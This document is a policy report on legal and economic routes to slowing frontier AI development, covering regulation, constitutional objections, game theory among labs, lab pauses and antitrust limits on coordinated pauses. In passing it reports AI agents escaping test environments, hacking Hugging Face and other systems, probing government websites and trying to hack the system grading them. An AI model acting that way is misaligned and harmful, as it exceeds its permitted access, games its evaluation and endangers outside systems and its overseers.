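Legal experts disagree about how far existing powers extend. An article in Lawfare argues that the Defense Production Act is an unlikely basis even for compulsory vetting of new models, and dismisses the other emergency laws more quickly. The Institute for Law & AI is more optimistic. Its *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the Act and the export rules could achieve some of the aims of a licensing system, but concludes that a robust licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

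Congress could require a licence for any training run above a certain size. The main federal proposal of 2026 does much less. In June two members of the House of Representatives, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft that would make large developers report on safety and submit to independent verification. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the laws at risk. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is trivial for a firm with revenue in the billions. California came closer to regulating training in 2024, when its legislature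 passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers, before training a large model, to have the ability to shut it down fully, including during training.

European regulators can impose much heavier penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission when a model's training computation passes 10²⁵ operations, or once they know it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a large training run before it ends, but it has no express power to stop one.

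The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, so its usefulness for a slowdown depends heavily on how far that exemption extends. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Act. The Commission can reply that developers of the largest models on the European market must reduce serious risks from their development as well as their use. It would have a weaker case against a company that trained a model only for its own researchers and never sold it in Europe.

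In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI much smarter than people and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The list of traits would be hard to get right. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI systems already in use. Developers could more easily work around a narrower list, much as OpenAI's researchers moved their chips to other models in August. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since said that a ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would apply to companies' research with unreleased models, which controls on sales do not cover. It would not require public ownership, but if Congress also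 adopted Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake, the government would share the losses from the ban.

### Constitutional objections

A company ordered to stop training would probably sue. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines three grounds on which courts might strike down limits on dangerous AI: the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers write it carefully.

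The First Amendment argument is that software is speech. In the 1990s EFF, a digital-rights group, challenged export controls on encryption programs and helped establish that "code is speech". It now makes the same objection to export controls on language models. But courts have allowed some regulation of what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because the order was aimed at the program's function. A compute cap would limit the number of operations a company performs, regardless of what the resulting model might express, so it should be easier to defend than a ban on publishing a model's parameters. Lin's ruling also suggests applying the same limit to every developer, because a limit on one company that had criticized the government could look like retaliation.

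Administrative law is the bigger obstacle for a president acting alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. More recently, the Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance. The Commerce Department would have trouble meeting that standard if it tried to use an export law to limit all large training runs. Congress could largely avoid the problem by setting the limit in a statute.

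The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give people and companies due process and equal protection, and the Fifth Amendment places similar limits on the federal government. Both also require governments to pay for property they take. Owners of chips idled by a pause might demand compensation on this basis. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of the landowners' property. Chips lose value much faster than land, but after this ruling a temporary pause seems easier to defend than a permanent ban.

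### Whether leaders want to use these powers

The legal obstacles matter less because American leaders are not trying to overcome them. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that the warnings were exaggerated and that the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium and argued that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China.

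Trump had already taken this position in May, when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he worried that it would weaken America's lead (PBS News, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*, 2026). The order he did sign in June relied on voluntary cooperation, but ten days later his administration forced Anthropic's models offline. Officials were evidently willing to restrict a particular product they considered dangerous, even when this hurt a leading American company, but they were no more willing than before to slow development in general. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious incident.

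This is also a problem for state control, because Trump would be in charge of a government AGI project. Private developers can at least stop without him. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. However, they have no antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow down together. The managers of a government project would need the president's permission even to slow down alone.

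China has shown how quickly a government can shut down a private industry. In July 2021 the Communist Party and the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects for children up to about age 15. Existing companies had to become nonprofits and could no longer raise money on the stock market or from foreign investors. The industry had been worth roughly $100 billion. By early 2022 the number of tutoring centers had fallen from about 124,000 to fewer than 10,000, according to the education ministry. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people. The state did not have to take over any of these companies, and they had no realistic prospect of challenging the ban in court.

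Although China's tutoring ban is good evidence of its leaders' power over private companies, it gives little reason to expect them to use that power on AI labs. They blamed tutoring for exhausting children and making them expensive to raise, and they did not need tutoring to compete with the United States. They think of AI very differently. Demand for tutoring continued after the ban, and many parents hired tutors secretly, often at higher prices. Some teachers posed as nannies or housekeepers.

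China's ban on Bitcoin mining the same year suggests that computing can also continue in secret, although a large data center is much harder to hide than a tutor. Miners earn the currency by running large numbers of specialized computers. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from nearly half in April 2021 to zero in July, and was back above a fifth by September. Some miners had probably kept working throughout and disguised their locations. They could spread their machines across many small sites, which would be much harder for a company training a frontier model on tens of thousands of connected chips.

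China also relaxed its tutoring ban over time. By 2024 its economy was weak, and the government wanted more jobs and consumer spending. Officials began to tolerate some of the tutoring they had suppressed three years earlier, without formally repealing the ban.

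## Whether competing firms can slow down by themselves

The president opposes a slowdown and no American law requires one, so for now only the people who run the AI companies can slow AGI development in the United States. Some of them think they can start slowing down without the government. The usual objection is that a firm that slows down will lose business to firms that don't, so no firm will go first.

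In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also spread caution, which he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

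Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this story but worries that some candidates will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised. His bigger complaint is that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which draws its rivals into both races. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The recruiting argument also works best for practices that a rival can copy without falling behind, such as publishing safety reports. A rival that copied a slowdown would fall behind. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even though both would be better off if neither did. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the labs expect to gain and lose.

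### Two firms, and then three

Suppose two equally strong firms, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race for a year. The numbers below are invented and measure what the year is worth to A. B's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

| What A does | What B does | Money only | With a shared disaster | With a third firm racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Races | Slows | 10 | 5 | −0.5 |
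| Slows | Races | 1 | −4 | −9.5 |
| Races | Races | 5 | −2.5 | −6.75 |

In a simple model, two firms, A and B, care only about money. If both slow down, they share the market and save on chips, so each gets 6. If both race, they still share the market but spend more, so each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 1. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, because 10 beats 6 and 5 beats 1. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 5, when they could have had 6 by both slowing down.

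Now suppose that racing could cause a disaster that would cost each firm 50 points, whichever firm caused it. The chance is 10% if one firm races and 15% if both do. The second racer adds less risk because one dangerous system is enough to cause the disaster. Each firm's expected loss is 5 points with one racer and 7.5 with two, which gives the fourth column. If B slows down, A now gets 6 by slowing and 5 by racing. But if B races, A still does better by racing.

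Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. Both firms may slow down, or both may race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If p is the probability that B will slow down, A's expected payoff is 10p − 4 from slowing down and 7.5p − 2.5 from racing, so slowing down is better for A only if p is above 60%.

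The firms' choices also depend on how large a loss they fear. If it is below 40 points, they are back in the prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 80, each would slow down even if the other raced. A firm whose leaders think the warnings are exaggerated will therefore race against one whose leaders are frightened, and the frightened firm has to take that into account.

A checkable pledge can work even if nobody is afraid. Suppose each firm promises to slow down as long as the other does, and inspectors can tell if either breaks its promise. With the money-only figures, a firm that cheats earns 10 points a year until the inspectors notice, and 5 a year after the other firm resumes racing. If the inspectors take a fraction t of the year to notice, the cheat earns 5 + 5t points that year. Keeping the promise earns 6, so cheating earns less if t is below one-fifth, which gives the inspectors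 about ten weeks. They would have less time if the cheat could keep its lead, which is likely once AI systems do much of the research.

The last column adds a third firm, C, that races whatever the others do. It takes 3 points of business from each of them. C alone creates a 10% chance of disaster, which rises to 15% if one of the others joins it and 17.5% if both do. C's racing puts A and B back in a prisoner's dilemma. When B slows down, A now gets −2 by slowing and −0.5 by racing. The risk of disaster no longer deters A from racing, because C already creates most of that risk and A would add only 5 percentage points.

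An inspected pact between A and B could still hold, since both would rather slow down together (−2) than race together (−6.75). But C might take more business from A and B if they slowed down than if they kept up with it. If C took more than 7.75 points from each of them after they slowed down, both would prefer to race. A pact among the leading firms can therefore hold if the outsider is far behind, but probably not if it is close. A law could force an American outsider to comply, but not a Chinese lab.

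### What the firms promised

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy said that the company would pause, even alone, if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This isn't surprising, whether or not the company's leaders feared a disaster, because slowing down while a rival races is the worst outcome in every column of the table.

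On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group, said it expected Anthropic to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. A firm can keep a promise like that without falling behind its competitors. However, two firms that had both made it could wait for each other indefinitely, and in June no developer had a way to verify what the others were doing.

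On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

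akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers that day. It had 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, as Willison (2026) noted, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

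*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary. They didn't have to agree that it was necessary yet, which probably helped attract so many people and both companies. The statement is good evidence that many people inside the labs would like a slowdown to be possible, but much weaker evidence of how many would accept one if it made their employer lose its lead.

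### OpenAI's pauses

By then, OpenAI had already stopped some of its training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. On 18 August, the company disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

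In September OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models, this time because agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had tightened its security and cut off internet access for frontier training.

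OpenAI's pauses show that a company in a close race can halt important training for weeks without a government order or a promise from its rivals. But OpenAI paused to fix problems in its own systems, and it would have borne much of the blame for another break-in. The pauses are weaker evidence about whether a firm would stop over risks that fall mostly on others, or how long it would hold back without a specific fault to fix.

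### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei proposed a more general slowdown on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI's growing ability to build its successors has sped up progress drastically since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident showed him what a group of badly aligned agents might do. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

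Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He also said that pacing does not mean halting training.

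The evaluators are the industry's closest equivalent to the inspectors in the two-firm example. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such access could matter a great deal, because a rival that relied on public releases could easily miss a broken promise. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic was clear only when the analysis included the company's internal models.

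By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But evaluators at Anthropic can't tell its managers what Google is doing. For a conditional promise to work, each firm needs evaluators whom the others trust, and those evaluators need permission to report a breach quickly. They also need a limit to check, because confirming that a company is following its own plan doesn't help if the plan is to go as fast as possible.

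Altman and Musk expressed support for the essay without committing to a slower schedule, although Altman said safety work did not have to wait for the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A leading firm could benefit if everyone slowed down and kept their relative positions. But the leader's slowing down would also make the most difference, so a rule against trusting leaders who propose a slowdown would leave very few useful volunteers.

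### The delay of 30 November

Anthropic drew heavy criticism in the weeks before its next announcement. On 18 November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The coalition accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

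The next day, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

The statement is weak evidence of support for a slowdown, because its signers included people who want AI to advance faster. They may have agreed only that Anthropic's behavior did not match its warnings. Still, a company that attracts employees and customers by being careful has more to lose from such an accusation than one that never claimed to be careful.

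On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. "Many" could mean almost any number, and keeping future models internal would pause only their release. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

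Six days later Anthropic did so to some extent, when Amodei announced in the sequel to his September essay that it had postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve the new model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident caused the delay, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

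Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, to work on alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers for detecting misuse. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

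The company still sells all its current models, including the two it released on 9 November. It also continues smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

He also announced that Anthropic will try a different kind of limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on all the leading companies and let a qualified agency lengthen it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on labs to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. This explanation is plausible because the longer wait would hurt Anthropic much more if its rivals did not have to observe it.

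The waiting period is one of five principles Amodei proposes for a federal law. The others are risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The government could use that power to block training inside a company as well as a public release. Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

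### How much time the delay gains

The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of postponing pre-training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is short because research continues in the meantime, and the company can use anything it learns in the later run.

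The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again each time the company trains a better model. If Anthropic observed it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, then in Lifland's model the full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. That estimate generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

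These figures are medians of wide distributions, from a model of events that have not happened. Lifland and his colleagues also want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. They think making the risk very small would take many years, and they favor limits on the computing power companies use for AI research over Amodei's capability thresholds. But the difference between a postponed run and a repeated wait doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Work shifted in much the same way when OpenAI restricted Astra in August.

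Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a rival's would grow by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic's would presumably grow too, since its research is continuing, so it is unlikely to fall that far behind. The delay may therefore set Anthropic back less than he suggests, and it slows development less for the same reason.

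### Investors and rivals

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan. This suggests investors did not expect the company to suffer badly from slowing down alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters figure of about 8% in early trading, which took the price to $98.85. The week before, the shares had dipped below their initial offering price of $83.

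The rise in Anthropic's share price shows that a chief executive can announce a short safety delay without an immediate shareholder revolt, but investors may not have welcomed the delay itself. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption could have attracted buyers. The company did not confirm the rumors, and some experts thought they were overblown. Investors also knew that the current models would stay on sale. They might react very differently to a year-long delay, or to a shorter one after a rival had taken the lead.

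No rival had publicly matched the delay by early December. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposals in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as something the labs would agree on together. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks it is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since developers would have to show their safeguards are sufficient before continuing, but OpenAI did not postpone any training when it published the proposals.

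The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. In terms of the payoff table, Anthropic had slowed a little while at least one competitor kept racing.

Rivals have had less than a week to change their training schedules, and Anthropic's delay runs until January at the earliest. OpenAI or Google could still follow, or may already be holding something back without announcing it. A competitor would also have to consider its lawyers' advice before openly matching the delay. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

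## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

The subscribers are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. A company can slow down on its own without violating section 1, but companies that agree with one another to slow down risk liability. Two rivals racing out of fear would need such an agreement, with somebody checking compliance, to stop racing.

### What section 1 forbids

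Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate businesses made an agreement that unreasonably restrained competition.

Under antitrust law, companies can make an agreement without writing it down or even discussing it. In the 1930s a Texas cinema chain sent a letter to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas raise their ticket prices. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it with one another, but in 1939 the Supreme Court found an agreement because each had gone along knowing that the plan involved the others.

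Rivals can also behave alike without agreeing. In *Twombly* (2007), the Court ruled that to avoid dismissal, a complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior. If OpenAI read about Anthropic's delay in the news and independently decided to delay too, it would not violate section 1.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court will not consider the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually treated this way. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show real harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products. The defendants can then try to show that the agreement also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have had the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most rule-of-reason cases, usually at the first step, so a company's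 lawyers care a great deal about which test a court will use.

A plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss, and can collect all of it from any one company in the pact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million people pay $20 a month for chatbots, and a court decides that an illegal pact made three months of service worth 5% less. The loss would be $150 million and the award $450 million. The Justice Department can also prosecute cartels as crimes, but it normally does so only for price-fixing and similar schemes.

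### What courts and regulators have done with safety arguments

The most important precedent for AI companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society said that competitive bidding would push engineers into cheap, careless designs and make bridges and buildings dangerous. The Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true, because in its view Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers. It said that an exception for "potentially dangerous goods and services" would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. An industry that believes it should be treated differently can ask Congress for an exemption, as the Court said again in 2021 when it ruled against limits on benefits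 for college athletes.

AI companies would have to distinguish their case from the engineers' case. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might treat them more leniently because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the companies. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who did not hire the engineer, and that did not help the engineers' society in court.

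In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1961 not to install a device that recycles engine fumes in cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year, though they could have done so a year earlier and at least some of them were willing. The companies settled that October without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to agree on when to install pollution controls, and to license their existing pollution-control patents royalty-free. The settlement set no precedent, but the case shows that the government considered an agreement about the timing of a technology illegal even without price-fixing.

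The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from the two groups and from Daimler met to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills. The Commission found that the carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had agreed not to compete on it. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development. It also told the companies that some of their technical cooperation was lawful, including work on common quality standards for AdBlue.

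The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would hold back one they consider dangerous. This difference would probably matter to an official deciding whether to bring a case. It would matter less to an American judge applying the reasoning in the engineers' case, because the engineers also said they were protecting the public.

### Sharing findings, sharing tests and waiting together

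Sharing safety findings carries the least antitrust risk of anything rival labs can do together. If OpenAI discovered that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes and warned Anthropic and Google, each company would still be free to act as it liked, and all three might end up with better products. Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason.

The risk is that the engineers mention more than hazards and fixes. If OpenAI adds that it is postponing its next model until March, its rivals learn that they can take their time too. So the labs would have to leave out launch dates, prices and training plans. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation exercise, but only on models already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the labs may have worried about how regulators would see work on unreleased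 ones.

A common test standard is somewhat riskier. Standards help customers compare products, and courts generally accept them if the process is fair. In 1980, Allied Tube, which made steel conduit for electrical wiring, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down approval of plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused in 1988 to shield it from antitrust liability. AI labs could avoid this problem by having independent experts write the tests and letting any developer take them. Each lab should also decide for itself how to respond to a bad result, because a standard that requires a company to stop training after a failed test limits output.

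An agreement to wait, for example, 60 days before every new training run carries the most legal risk of these arrangements. The companies would be promising one another to improve their products later than they otherwise would, and a court could treat that as a plain limit on output. Courts hesitate to condemn unfamiliar practices per se, and no court has ruled on a safety pause, so the labs might be allowed to justify the agreement under the rule of reason. They could hardly deny that the wait slows improvement, since that is its purpose, and the engineers' case rules out arguing that competition itself is dangerous. They could argue that customers cannot judge an AI system's safety for themselves and will trust the whole market more if every developer takes time to test. That argument is a decent defense of a common test, but it is strained for a wait that applies whether or not a model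 has passed.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed an intermediate scheme in which an evaluator tests models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes when the danger is under control. Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions. The risk is low if every lab decides for itself whether to pause, and high if the labs sign an agreement. They can reduce it by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, and a court could find that the contracts rest on an understanding among the labs.

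Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work are also the evidence that would convict the companies. Notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague public statement in favor of caution is much safer in court, but it does almost nothing to get a competitor to slow down.

OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. This promise could raise antitrust problems. Stopping would be OpenAI's own decision, but Felstead thinks the assistance could turn the arrangement into an agreement, because the other project would presumably have to consent.

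### Lawful ways to slow down

| Route | Could it cover a fixed wait by all the leading labs? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone | Yes, if they have no understanding with one another | A lab that goes first may fall behind |
| A law orders the wait | Yes | Congress has to pass it |
| Labs lobby together for a law | No, it protects only the lobbying | They can't start waiting together in the meantime |
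| Review letter from an agency | Possibly | Other people can still sue |
| Research joint-venture statute | No | It excludes limits on output |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly | The president's officials have to approve it |
| Exemption by Congress | Yes, if the wording is broad enough | It would not apply in Europe |

Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait are independent decisions, which a company can announce publicly. An offer to slow down if others do is legally riskier. It is not an agreement until somebody accepts it, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can act against an unaccepted offer under a different statute. In 2006, the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets, after the company used a call with investors to propose a truce in a price war. Anthropic's conditional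 promise in June resembles that proposal in form, though its purpose is very different.

A slowdown ordered by law almost completely removes the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone. In 1986 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to rent control in Berkeley, California, because the city had imposed the rent ceiling, rather than landlords agreeing on it. If Congress enacted the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has proposed, companies could follow it without worrying about section 1.

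The companies may also lobby for such a law together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign jointly for laws that would hurt truckers, whatever their motives. But rivals can't restrain trade to pressure the government. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal per se, even if their cause was good. By the same reasoning, AI labs could sign a joint letter asking Congress for a pause, but they could not agree to stop training until Congress responded.

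Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A letter would reassure the labs about the department's current officials, but it would not bind the subscribers, state attorneys general or the department's next leaders. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, find that both this procedure and notification under the joint-venture statute are too slow or unavailable for the labs' security problems. The agencies can set faster deadlines, as they did in March 2020, when they promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days.

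The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the joint-venture statute, guarantees that courts will judge a research venture by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the venture can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act would suit a joint laboratory for alignment research but not a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that limit what members research outside the venture. Felstead suggests amending it to allow limits that respond to a specific danger and expire after a set time.

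Presidents mostly use the Defense Production Act to give orders to industry, but it also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors. Congress set an expiry date for most of the Act's powers, but not for this one. The president's delegate must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, and the attorney general must find that no plan less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the companies' meetings. Participants then have a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement.

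The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It held a public meeting in May and had the agreement in place in August, which is fast for a government but slow compared with AI development. The well-known agreements all concern supplying things such as ships, fuel and masks. An agreement to produce less of something would be new, though the wording about helping to provide for the national defense might be broad enough to cover it. A president who thinks national defense requires beating China in AI is unlikely to try it.

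Congress could also write an antitrust exemption, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allowed competitors to exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead treats this as a model for AI, but an exemption for sharing information would not cover agreements to slow development. It could also lapse, as the 2015 law did for several weeks in autumn 2025.

David Sacks was right to say that Amodei and Altman need nobody's permission to slow down, as long as each acts alone. If they acted together, encouragement from a presidential adviser would not exempt them from antitrust law. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. The Court ruled that officials' tacit approval did not give the companies immunity.

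### The argument over a waiver

Companies had less official guidance in 2026 than two years earlier because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The guidelines dated from 2000, and the agencies are working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in the new guidelines. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University asked for more certainty about standards and safety testing.

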